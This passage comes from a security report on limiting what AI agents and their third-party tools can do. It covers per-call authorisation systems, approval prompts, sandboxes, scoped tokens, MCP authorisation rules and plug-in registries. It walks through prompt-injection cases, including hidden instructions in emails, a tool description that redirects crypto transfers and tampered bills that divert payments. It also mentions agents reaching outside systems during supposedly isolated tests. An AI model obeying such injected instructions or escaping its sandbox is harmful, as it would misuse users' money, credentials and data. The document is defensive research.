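PORTICO extends or ends a right based on events from trusted sources, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself launched. The model cannot extend or end a right by reporting that it has finished a subtask. After a right to open a file ends, the file's name may remain in the model's context, but the model needs a new grant to open the file again.

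For comparison, Santos-Grueiro ran the same system without the withdrawal step. Both versions completed all ten test tasks, but the comparison system let the agent reuse its old rights after the subtask had ended in all ten runs, while PORTICO never did. In six further cases where an old handle would have allowed a forbidden write, the comparison system carried out every write and PORTICO carried out none. These tests confirm that withdrawal works, but they cannot show how often agents misuse leftover rights, because each test included an attempt to do so.

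In the invoice case, the consultant might also ask the agent to summarise this week's messages after it sends the invoice. If her right to send email through the agent ends once Dana has the invoice, an instruction hidden in one of those messages cannot make the agent send another email.

### Offering the agent fewer tools

Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, applies least privilege at the start of a session. A small model reads the user's first message and assigns the task to one of six types, such as summarising, web research or email. AgentWarden then gives the agent only the tools for that type. An agent that summarises documents gets 4 tools instead of 15, and none of the 4 can run commands or start other agents. About 12% of sessions fit no type clearly and get a read-only set of tools.

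Sidik and Rokach reason that an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't know about, which is true of attacks that need an extra tool. AgentWarden also checks calls as they occur, and in a batch of 500 tasks it blocked all 70 attempts to run a shell command. But an email task needs tools for reading and sending, and an attacker who wants the consultant's agent to send her invoices elsewhere needs only those two.

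Tests of PORTICO also suggest that checking each call matters more than limiting the menu shown to the model. When Santos-Grueiro showed the model a much broader menu but kept the same checks on each call, the agent still caused no forbidden effects. With the broader menu, PORTICO blocked more attempts in one set of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

AgentWarden was meant to learn the right tools for each task type from experience. In production testing, both learned policies collapsed to offering a single memory-search tool for every type, so the system fell back on hand-written lists. In a separate trial, AgentWarden missed shell commands that one agent program, DeepAgents, ran on the local machine. AgentWarden reads the tool calls in a model's responses, and DeepAgents could run these commands without producing such a call.

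### What the checks stop and what they cost

AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces, pairs 97 ordinary tasks with injected instructions to make 949 attack cases. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 attack cases from ten fields. PORTICO's figures come from Santos-Grueiro's own coding tasks and compare PORTICO with a fixed list of permitted tools and paths. The other rows compare each system with an undefended agent.

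| System and test | Attacks or violations, without → with | Task completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| TraceGrant, AgentDojo | 9.6% → 0% | 85.3% → 80.7% |
| TraceGrant, ASB | 85.0% → 0% | 84.0% → 80.5% |
| PACE, AgentDojo with Qwen | 48.0% → 0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |
| PACE, AgentDojo with DeepSeek | 99.8% → 5.1% | 75.7% → 75.3% |
| PACE, AgentDojo with GPT | 100% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |
| PORTICO, coding tasks | 82% → 0% | 97% → 87% |
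| AgentWarden, AgentDojo | 90.3% → 88.9% | 90.7% → 89.7% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences. TraceGrant and PACE both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AgentDojo, but under 10% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model in the TraceGrant study, compared with nearly all of them in the PACE study. This is partly because PACE reports the rate for the most successful group of attacks, while TraceGrant reports an overall rate. TraceGrant therefore reached zero on AgentDojo from a much lower starting rate.

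TraceGrant's zero on ASB is also partly due to the benchmark's set-up. ASB attacks an agent by adding malicious tools, and TraceGrant builds its grants from a list of tools that it recorded before those were added. If a user had installed a malicious tool herself, it would already be on that list. TraceGrant still raised the share of legitimate ASB tasks that the agent completed under attack from 42% to 83%. It lengthened the average AgentDojo task from 23 seconds to 30.

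PORTICO's score of zero violations is less surprising than it looks, because the same contract defines both what PORTICO blocks and what the scorer counts as a violation. The loss of completed tasks is more informative. On tasks that required access beyond the starting set, PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the fixed list. A version that could not grant extra access finished only 21%, so most of PORTICO's usefulness came from letting the agent request more access.

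PACE has the broadest tests, covering eight benchmarks and three model families. It had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in another 14. Its weakest result was on one version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where 31% of attacks on the GPT model succeeded. Li, Wang and colleagues also let an automated attacker adapt to the defence on 30 cases. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with so few cases, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

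A test of which parts of PACE matter ran 1,167 cases on a Qwen model, with every combination of three components switched on or off. One of these components, boundary adaptation, adjusts what happens at the point of execution and mainly reduces refusals.

| Components switched on | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
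| Path check | 0% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Effect check | 0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3% | 76.8% | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| All three | 0% | 67.2% | 0% | 33.3% |

The path check stops attacks here by blocking nearly every call, because most useful calls depend on something the agent has read. The effect check stops almost as many attacks and allows far more useful work. On a third benchmark, PASB, the effect check stopped every attack, while the path check alone let 31% succeed. Boundary adaptation adds little security by itself, but when combined with the effect check, it cut refusals on the MCPTox benchmark from 99.3% to 1.6%.

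In the ablation, several smaller combinations were as secure as all three components together, so the results give no security reason to prefer the full system. They also weaken the paper's claim that PACE lowers the completion rate by at most three percentage points. The claim holds on the full benchmarks, but on this selection of cases the completion rate on AgentDyn fell by half.

### What a person approves

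An approval prompt is a per-call check in which a person makes the comparison. Saltzer and Schroeder's term for this is a "prescript", a rule that somebody must follow before access, which gives a human the chance to judge whether the access is necessary. A person can use knowledge that no grant contains. For example, the consultant may remember that Dana left Marlow last week.

Her judgement depends on what the prompt shows. She learns almost nothing from "Allow `send_email`?", but she can notice a mistake if the prompt includes Dana's address and the name of the attachment. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 incident reports, found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows all the code in that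 script to run.

The options an approval prompt gives the user also matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let the user edit a call before approving it, approve a whole plan at once, or answer prompts only when an action would leave the sandbox. With an edit button, the consultant could correct Dana's address instead of refusing the email and starting again.

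*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests designs that bind an approval to the effect shown to the approver, so that the agent cannot use it for anything else. With simulated approvers, the agent completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks under every such design, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. This suggests that approvals can be this specific without frequent prompts. However, simulated approvers do not get tired, so the result does not show how carefully people would read the prompts.

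### What happens as prompts multiply

At the time Anthropic introduced automated approval, Claude Code by default asked the user before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turn prompts off entirely. Of the 290 incident reports, 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically.

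Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one prompt in a hundred were dangerous.

A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because even the early rate was low, fatigue explains only part of the failure. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over a session. Anthropic ran the comparison and used it to justify a change to its own product, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

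Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve prompts for single actions with little thought. That may be right, but people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, so a rejection doesn't necessarily show that they spotted a danger.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action, and about 40% of the excessive actions went through. Another group first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

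The second group answered fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but let about 60% of the excessive actions through. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions while the agent was working. They had themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so cannot say which feature caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that seeing fewer prompts does not always improve people's judgement.

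*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval need not mean growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving. It also raises the question of what a refusal achieves if the agent can find another way. If the consultant refuses to let the agent email the invoice and it uploads the invoice to a file-sharing site instead, her refusal has blocked one call without preventing the disclosure. A check on effects would have to cover both routes.

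*Approve What, Exactly?* models fatigue by assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy depends on how strong this effect is assumed to be, but fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. A checker with a precise grant could approve the email to Dana without prompting the user, and prompt only for an email that contains a password.

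### Grants that are too broad or too narrow

A comparison made by a person or a program can only be as good as the grant of authority it relies on. Liao and colleagues compared the grants that TraceGrant drafted for the 97 AgentDojo tasks with grants that two people had prepared by hand. They found that 92 of TraceGrant's grants were equivalent in substance, 5 were too narrow and none were too broad. With only 97 tasks, the true rate of overly broad grants could still be as high as about 3.7%, and the hand-prepared grants can also have gaps.

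A separate test exposed such a gap. An attacker with full knowledge of TraceGrant's design was given 100 high-risk cases, and two attacks succeeded. In the first, a user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number and the amount. The grant specified the bill as the source of both values, so TraceGrant approved the payment, although a value's source does not prove that it is genuine. TraceGrant's records afterwards correctly confirmed that the money had gone to the attacker.

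In the second, a user asked the agent to adjust her rent after a notice from her landlord. The attacker had added a new account number to the notice. TraceGrant required proof for the amount but not for the recipient, which was an optional argument of the payment tool, so the agent sent the rent to the new account. The task came from AgentDojo, so a comparison that found no broad grants had probably missed the same omission in the hand-made version.

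A limit on each call can also allow too much when the agent repeats the call. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attack that split a payment into small pieces always succeeded when the policy had no limit on the total and always failed when it had one.

Agents complete fewer tasks when their grants are narrow. In additional tests, some of them on real software projects, PORTICO finished 31 of 42 tasks, while a version that never withdrew rights finished all 42. Some contracts ended a right before the agent had finished using it and offered no trusted way to get it back. AgentWarden's classifier blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files in its batch of 500 tasks, partly because nearly all its training examples were calls that should be blocked.

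The user's wording limits what any of these systems can derive. "Email the July invoice to Dana" specifies the recipient, the file and how many emails to send. "Sort out my invoices" could cover sending reminders, correcting amounts or deleting duplicates. A narrow reading would bring back the permission prompts, and a broad one would authorise actions the consultant never intended.

### After an allowed call

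Per-call authorisation adds the user's request u to the earlier rule g(n, x, h), so the rule can now allow an email for one request and block the same email for another. But the rule still does not depend on the server's code, so a third-party email service could deliver invoice 1043 to Dana and send a hidden copy to somebody else.

TraceGrant's guarantee assumes that the tool does exactly what the call specifies. The guarantee from Li, Wang and colleagues does not cover hidden secondary calls inside a tool, and PORTICO's monitor relies on a correct catalogue of each tool's effects. Human review has the same limitation, because even a clear prompt can describe only the effects that the client knows about.

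The check does limit what the agent hands over. A dishonest email service gets only one invoice and Dana's address from the agent, not the rest of the folder. But if the consultant has also given that service a token for her whole mailbox, it can read her messages without any call from the agent, so the checker cannot block it.

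## Isolating tools and restricting their credentials

Whoever sets up an agent (the deployer) can limit an extension without knowing how it behaves, by restricting what its process can reach and what its credentials allow. For example, the consultant can keep an email service from reading her mailbox by giving it a token that only allows sending messages.

Like the rule g for tool calls, isolation does not depend on the server's code c, but it limits what any code can do. Let L be the effects that the boundary around the extension's process lets through, and S the effects that outside services will carry out for somebody with the extension's credentials. Then, for every possible c,

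eff(n, x, c, w) ⊆ L ∪ S.

If everything in L ∪ S is authorised, the extension is under control even if its author is malicious. But the deployer has to be right about both sets. The boundary must have no holes, and S must include anything the extension can do with credentials its author built in.

### What each kind of isolation can block

| Where the extension runs | Files the deployer can block | Network connections the deployer can block | Processes the deployer can block | What stays open |
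|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the client | Only those blocked for the whole client | Only those blocked for the whole client | Only those blocked for the whole client | The client's memory and the secrets in it |
| Separate process | None by default; any folder, with operating-system rules | None by default; all or some, with such rules | None by default; new programs, with such rules | Without rules, everything the user's account can reach |
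| WebAssembly | All except the folders granted | All except those granted | All | Whatever the deployer grants |
| Container or virtual machine | All except the folders shared with it | All except those on an allow list | Those outside it | Granted access, and flaws in the isolation software |
| Third party's remote server | Those on the deployer's machine, but none on the server | The client's connection to the server, but not the server's own | Those on the deployer's machine, but none on the server | Everything the operator does with the data and tokens it receives |

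A plug-in that runs inside the client, such as an OpenClaw plug-in, has the client's permissions. Moving it to a separate process helps little by itself, because that process usually runs under the same user account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding operating-system restrictions. On Linux, for example, seccomp limits which requests a process can make to the kernel, and AppArmor and SELinux limit which resources it can use.

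WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a small virtual machine. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) explains that these programs cannot interact with anything outside the virtual machine by default. The host grants access through an interface called WASI. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) presents a scanner that uses WASI to limit a tool to one data folder and a few chosen settings, and to deny or mediate its network connections. But most MCP servers are ordinary Python or JavaScript programs, and many will not run in WebAssembly. The scanner can run these servers directly, without the same containment, and its developers advise putting an operating-system sandbox around them.

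Containers can run ordinary programs, so they are the more practical choice for most servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) would require containers or virtual machines, with read-only files by default, a list of permitted network addresses, and limits on memory, computing time and disk space. The container should also inherit no credentials from the machine. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there may let a program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system and a stronger boundary, which the hardware helps enforce.

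When a third party runs a tool on its own remote server, the code stays off the user's machine but is also out of the user's control. A company that wants to keep third-party code off its laptops and still confine it can run the code in a remote sandbox it controls.

### AgentBound and its permission manifests

A container needs a list of what to let through. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) takes this list from a manifest and enforces it, much as Android apps declare the permissions they need. The manifest uses a fixed vocabulary that covers files, environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts, often including access keys), commands, network connections, and devices such as the camera.

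1. The server's manifest declares general capabilities, such as reading files and opening outgoing connections.
2. When the client launches the server, it turns these into specific permissions, such as one folder or one web address, and asks the user to agree. Fixed permissions can come from the manifest, but the user has to approve changing ones, such as a different folder, each time.
3. The enforcement program, AgentBox, starts the server in a Docker container with only those permissions. If the client requests something that the manifest does not cover, AgentBox stops the launch.
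4. AgentBox installs the server's package in the container, looks up the numerical addresses of the permitted sites and blocks all other traffic.

One malicious server in the tests offers Google Maps searches. Its code assembles a different address from character codes, so a reviewer who searches the code for suspicious addresses may not find it. AgentBox still blocks the connection because it allows the server to connect only to Google's address.

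The fourth step leaves two gaps. The package installs before the network restrictions apply, so code that runs during installation could contact any site. And many websites share an IP address with others on the same hosting service, so a rule that permits one site can also allow access to others that nobody approved.

A manifest also needs a trustworthy author. Because AgentBox enforces the manifest, developers are more likely to request too much access than too little, as with phone apps, and the user has to notice the excess when she consents.

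### How accurate the generated manifests are

Bühler and colleagues also built a manifest generator so that developers can correct a draft instead of starting from scratch. One language model reads the server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests. A second model compares them with the code and merges them. The researchers ran the generator twice on each of 296 of the most popular MCP servers, using different vocabularies, at a total cost of $99.25.

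They give its accuracy as 80.9%, based on a small number of replies. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' maintainers, and 74% got no answer. Maintainers accepted 17 and rejected 4, and another 4 were still under discussion. The 80.9% is the share accepted among the 21 that were decided. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the true rate could lie between about 58% and 95%. Maintainers who answer may also differ from those who do not.

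For a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, 24 each. The generated versions matched 787 of the 816 yes-or-no entries (96.5%), and 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. The percentage overstates the generator's accuracy, because few servers use a camera or Bluetooth, and a generator gets those entries right by leaving them out. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generator had omitted. With AgentBox, an omission probably breaks a feature until somebody corrects the manifest. The other 6 were capabilities that the generator had added, which give the server access it does not need.

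That holds for harmless code, but a generator that reads a malicious server may list the attacker's address as one the server normally needs. The security tests do not cover this case, because the manifests for altered servers came from the original, harmless versions and the researchers wrote the others by hand.

### Which servers AgentBound can confine

The security tests used 14 malicious or deliberately vulnerable servers from two public collections. AgentBox stopped all the attacks in eight servers and some in a ninth. It blocked attacks that needed a file, command or address outside the permissions, but not those that stayed within them.

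In one of the failures, the description of a server that tells the time also instructs the model to send any cryptocurrency transfer to a different recipient. The time server isn't involved in the transfer itself, which the model makes through the user's legitimate wallet tool, using a service that the tool is allowed to contact. Another server has a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands into a request, and AgentBox cannot block them without also blocking access to the database that the server is meant to search.

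Running a server in the container slows it only slightly. Startup took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, and operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 milliseconds longer on Linux.

The servers' needs are a bigger obstacle. According to the generated manifests, 83% of the 296 servers need outgoing connections, 80% read environment variables and 74% read files. Tight limits can work if each need is specific. A weather server, for example, may need one address and one access key. But a browser needs most of the web, and a general-purpose shell needs most of the computer's files and programs, so tight limits would make them useless. A container can still protect the rest of the machine from these tools. The current version of AgentBox also covers only files, environment variables and network connections in detail, while access to a camera or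 microphone is all or nothing.

### One repository or the whole account

Even when a process is restricted, its credentials determine which of its requests a remote service will carry out. A scoped credential permits only certain operations on certain resources, and a short-lived one expires after a set time.

Suppose a programmer installs a third-party tool, `find_bugs`, to look for errors in one private repository, `billing-app`. The tool runs in a container that can connect only to the service that hosts her company's code. She can give it a token that grants only read access to `billing-app`, or the token she uses for everything.

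| What the tool attempts | Read-only token for `billing-app` | Her full token |
|---|---|---|
| Read `billing-app` | Works | Works |
| Read the company's other private repositories | Refused | Works, for all that she can open |
| Change the code in `billing-app` | Refused | Works |
| Make the repository public | Refused | Works, if she has the right to |
| Delete the repository | Refused | Works, if she has the right to |
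| Copy `billing-app` to the tool author's own account on the same service | Works, with a token that the author hid in the tool | Works, with the same hidden token |

The tool's name, description, code and container are the same in both columns. The narrow token prevents four serious effects however the tool behaves, because the hosting service enforces the restriction.

The last row shows why S must include the author's own credentials. The container allows the connection because it goes to the permitted service, and the author's token allows the upload. A gateway outside the container could block this upload by removing any token the tool supplies and attaching the programmer's read-only token, which the tool would then never hold.

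If a token expires after an hour, a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. Expiry does not protect against a tool that misuses the token immediately, and copying a repository may take only a few seconds.

Suppose the programmer now wants the tool to correct the errors too. It needs write access, which would also let it add a hidden weakness to the billing program. No token can allow good corrections while blocking bad ones, but she can reduce the danger by letting the tool write only to a separate copy and merging its changes after somebody has read them.

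### What the current MCP specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules for tokens in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It is part of the revision of 28 July 2026, which is still current, and the next is scheduled for 30 March 2027. The rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a desktop assistant requests documents from a file store, which is the MCP server. An authorisation server determines what access the user has granted and issues a token. The assistant presents the token, and the file store checks it before returning any documents.

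Several requirements limit the damage from a misused token. The client must name the server it wants the token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. The server also must not pass the client's token to another service. If a dishonest server tries to use the token elsewhere, an honest service that checks who the token was issued for will refuse it. The July revision also tightened the rules for clients that deal with several authorisation servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.

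The rules for scopes, the named permissions in a token, are less strict. Clients "should" request only the scopes they need. When a tool needs another scope, the server refuses the call and names the missing one, and the client can request a new token that adds it to the scopes it already had. The procedure has no step for giving up a scope, whereas PORTICO withdraws a right when the subtask it was granted for ends.

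A client that receives no guidance at the start requests every scope the server lists as supported. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client cannot judge which scopes a particular service needs, so the user and the authorisation server should decide. The server's developer should list only the minimum scopes for basic use, because a user shown a long consent page listing every scope may well accept it.

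The larger gaps arise where MCP's authorisation rules do not apply. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's machine and exchange messages directly with the client should take their credentials from the environment instead of using the authorisation procedure. If the deployer starts such a server with all their environment variables, the server can read every key among them, including keys for services it does not need.

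A remote server that follows every rule may still have more access than the client's token shows. The consultant's token for the invoicing server controls what her client can request from that server. What the firm can do to her accounts depends on the separate credentials it uses for the accounting service. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorisation in an MCP system can span several services and organisations. A careful deployer therefore has to check the permissions a server has on other services as well as those on the first connection.

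### The confused deputy

A program with broad rights can do harm without being malicious if someone with fewer rights gets it to act for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such a program at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, give the steps.

1. A compiler has the right to update the system's billing file. Ordinary users do not.
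2. The compiler also lets each user name a file for its debugging notes.
3. A user gives the name of the billing file.
4. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file. It may, so the notes overwrite the bills.

The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and a file's name did not indicate which authority to use. Hardy used the case to argue for capabilities. If the user had needed to provide an access token for the debugging file instead of its name, she could not have provided one for the billing file, because she had no right to it.

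An agent can become a confused deputy when a stranger's web page leads it to misuse its owner's rights. A tool server that holds one powerful token for a whole company can become one too. If an intern's agent asks the server for the salary list, the database accepts the server's token and returns the list. The server should use a token limited to the intern's rights, or check those rights before it queries the database.

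Model Context Protocol describes a subtler version involving a proxy, an MCP server that connects many clients to another company's service using the same identity for all of them.

1. A user connects through the proxy and agrees to let it use her account. The company stores a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives an internet address of his own for the reply.
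3. He sends the user a link that starts a new request for access. When she clicks it, the company recognises the cookie and the proxy's usual identity, and skips the consent page.
4. The proxy sends an authorisation code to the attacker's address. He exchanges it for a token and can now act as the user.

Each party's check is correct, but nobody has asked the user whether she approves the attacker's client. The proxy therefore has to get her consent for each client before it contacts the company, and its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the address the reply will be sent to. The July 2026 revision deprecated the registration method that this attack uses, but Model Context Protocol notes that the attack still works against some proxies.

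### Data sent to permitted destinations

Narrow permissions do not control what a tool puts in a permitted message. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested unmodified third-party MCP servers in an isolated network and found that permissions for single calls could not detect sensitive content sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. Firewalls have the same problem. A tool that is allowed to send error reports to its developer can include a customer's address in one, and encryption can hide the address from any filter that sees only the destination.

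The deployer can limit the data it gives a tool. For example, a tool that counts late invoices needs dates and amounts but not customers' names. Limiting data is often the best protection against a remote service, whose operator can copy any data it receives. It does not work for an email service, which needs the recipient and text to deliver an email.

### Testing the isolation

In 2026, agents reached outside systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated, so deployers have to test isolation rather than infer it from the settings. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that helps with this by running MCP servers for email, files, cloud services and similar work in a container and recording the requests they send to outside services. The recorder intercepts only web traffic, so a tester needs another way to detect data that leaves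 by other routes, such as DNS lookups, which turn a site's name into a numerical address.

A test of a sandbox should also show that the attack works without it. Otherwise, a bug in the attack code could look like successful isolation. Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that steals the private key that lets a user log in to other computers. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but could not send it. In the full sandbox, it could not read the key.

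## Who answers for third-party tools

Whoever deploys an agent can set up sandboxes and issue tokens with narrow permissions. But the deployer did not write the extension, usually cannot repair it, and has no way to warn the other people who installed it. Repairs and warnings are the responsibility of the publisher who wrote the extension, the registry that lists it and the vendor of the client that loads it. The user is also partly responsible, since only she knows what she wanted done.

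### What each party can know, change and revoke

| Party | What it can know | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The code, its suppliers and, if it runs a server, every request | The next version of the files; its own server at any time | A release, or the whole service if it runs the server |
| Registry | The listed files, the publisher's account, scan results and users' reports | A listing's name, owner and visibility; its admission rules | The listing and the publisher's account |
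| Client vendor | How the client loads and checks extensions | Default settings, prompts and checks | An extension on every machine, if the client has a block list |
| Deploying organisation | Its own credentials, data, logs and approved extensions | Allow lists, sandboxes and the scope of tokens | Tokens, network access and copies on machines that it manages |
| User | What she asked for, and often whether the result is right | Her request and her choice of extension | Her consent, and copies on her own machine |

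The publisher knows the most about an extension, but a malicious publisher will not share what it knows. The registry can protect all future users but cannot reach people who have already installed the extension. The deployer can cut off a harmful extension within minutes but often knows very little about its code.

One sensible way to divide responsibility is to hold each party to what it is best placed to do. Client vendors would answer for checking downloaded files against their pins, the check that was missing in Plugin4Shell. Registries would answer for listings under false names, and deployers would answer for granting too much access, such as giving a tool that counts invoices a token for the whole mailbox. Responsibility is harder to assign to users, because if a prompt showed a command but not its effects, a user's click is poor evidence that she accepted those effects.

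Some duties fall on both the plug-in's publisher and the client vendor. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* asks plug-in developers to request only the access they need and to use the client's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. The publisher has to label the action as destructive, and the vendor has to provide a prompt that people can understand. If either fails to do so, the user may never see a useful warning.

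Other duties, such as repairing a vulnerable skill, may have no owner. ClawHub accepts reports of malicious listings, impersonation, and credentials or permissions that a listing fails to declare. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs anyone who finds a vulnerability in a third-party skill's own code to its publisher, because ClawHub does not maintain or patch that code. If the publisher has abandoned the project, nobody has to repair the code, and a deployer can only confine the skill, fix a private copy or stop using the skill.

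### From a report to a removal

Suppose a ClawHub skill called `expense-helper` files expense claims and also sends the user's access keys to a stranger. Four hundred people have installed it by the time one of them notices the outgoing connection in her firewall log.

1. She reports the skill. An early page in OpenClaw's *docs* requires her to give a reason, which ClawHub records.
2. ClawHub hides the skill automatically once more than three people have reported it. Moderators can act sooner by placing a severe case on hold.
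3. A moderator confirms the theft, removes the listing and bans the publisher. The ban also cancels the publisher's ClawHub tokens, so he cannot publish from that account.
4. The 400 installed copies keep working. Each is a folder on somebody's machine, and the agent can load it without contacting the registry.
5. Each deployer has to find and delete the folder, look for anything the skill placed elsewhere, and replace every key that it could read.

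The first three steps affect only ClawHub's listings and accounts. ClawHub cancels only the publisher's own tokens, so the stolen keys remain valid until their owners replace them. Removing the harmful clones from the skills.sh registry likewise left the installed copies in place.

A client could close part of this gap by checking a list of withdrawn extensions before it loads any extension. The list would have to identify files by hash as well as by name, because a user may have renamed the folder. Whoever maintains the list could also disable software on strangers' machines, and a mistaken entry could stop legitimate work everywhere at once. A company might reasonably want the client to block a listed extension and alert an administrator, while a private user might prefer a warning.

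User reports are also slow when few people notice the harm. If one installer in a thousand recognises the theft and reports it, the fourth report arrives after 4,000 installations on average. Hiding skills after fewer reports would speed this up but make it easier for a few people to hide a competitor's skill. ClawHub limits this abuse by allowing each user at most 20 active reports, letting moderators restore hidden skills, and treating misuse of reports as grounds for action against an account.

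### Which registry rules followed which failures

ClawHub introduced user reports and automatic hiding after the ClawHavoc campaign. These measures deal with harmful listings after they appear but don't establish who published them.

Some ClawHub plug-in names begin with a scope, such as `@openclaw/`, that indicates the publisher. In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security examined all 1,508 plug-ins in the catalogue and found scopes on 557. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports that 23 of these used the official `@openclaw` or `@clawhub` scope but belonged to unrelated accounts. One was named `@openclaw/security-gate`. All 23 could execute code, but Manifold read them and found nothing malicious. HEAL Security reports that 15 accounts were involved.

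By early May, OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* already stated that the registry rejects a package if its scope does not match its owner. The weakness seems to have been in older listings. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published. A registry that adds an identity rule therefore has to check its existing catalogue as well as new submissions.

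HEAL Security reports that by 19 June ClawHub had removed all 23 from its public listings and added a procedure for disputes over names. A claimant now submits public evidence, such as the history of a source repository, and OpenClaw staff may reserve the name, transfer it, rename the package or hide it. On 14 June, ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety* did not yet mention this procedure.

ClawHub has since added daily checks for signs that a publisher is abusing the registry. A publisher who crosses a threshold can receive an automatic warning with a deadline, and ClawHub may act against the account if the next eligible scan after that deadline gives the same result. The checks could catch a publisher who uploads hundreds of near-copies even if no user has reported them yet. ClawHub has not tied the checks to a particular incident.

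Verifying a name stops impersonation but not the theft of an account. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, describes one such theft in March 2026. An attacker took over the account of a main maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week. The attacker left the axios source code unchanged but made new releases depend on another package, whose installation script downloaded a program for controlling the victim's computer. A check that the publisher's account owned the name would have passed, because the attacker was using the maintainer's real account.

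Axios is ordinary software, but coding agents often install packages like it. Liu points out that an agent won't read the list of changes first, although many human developers probably don't either.

### What Agent Plugins 1.0 standardises

Publishers used to need a separate package for each client. Agent Plugins 1.0, announced in August 2026, defines a common package format. Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed it together, and Google announced in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more* that it had since joined them. Anthropic created the skill format the packages use, but according to API Evangelist, it was not on the steering committee or the list of compatible clients at launch.

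A package is a folder with fixed places for its contents. The manifest is in `plugin.json`, skills are in `skills/`, and MCP server settings are in `mcp.json`. The manifest's only required fields are the format version and the plug-in's name. The table shows how Agent Plugins treats four matters that affect security.

| Matter | What version 1.0 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Paths to the package's own files must stay inside the package | What a program from the package may read, change or contact once it runs |
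| Credentials | Publishers must not put secrets in the settings for MCP servers | How clients obtain and store credentials, and which environment variables a server inherits |
| Provenance | Nothing; fields for the author and the source repository are optional | Whether those fields are true, and how anyone would verify them |
| Trust | Nothing | Publisher identity, signatures, approval and company policy |

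The specification's path rules require a client to reject a server whose program is at `../bin/server`, outside the package, but to accept one at `./bin/server`. The specification warns that these rules "do not sandbox a plugin subprocess", so once the accepted program starts, it may open any file that the user can. A package can also start a program by name alone, and one of the specification's examples uses `npx`, which can download and run JavaScript packages. A reviewer may therefore approve every file in a plug-in without seeing the code that will run.

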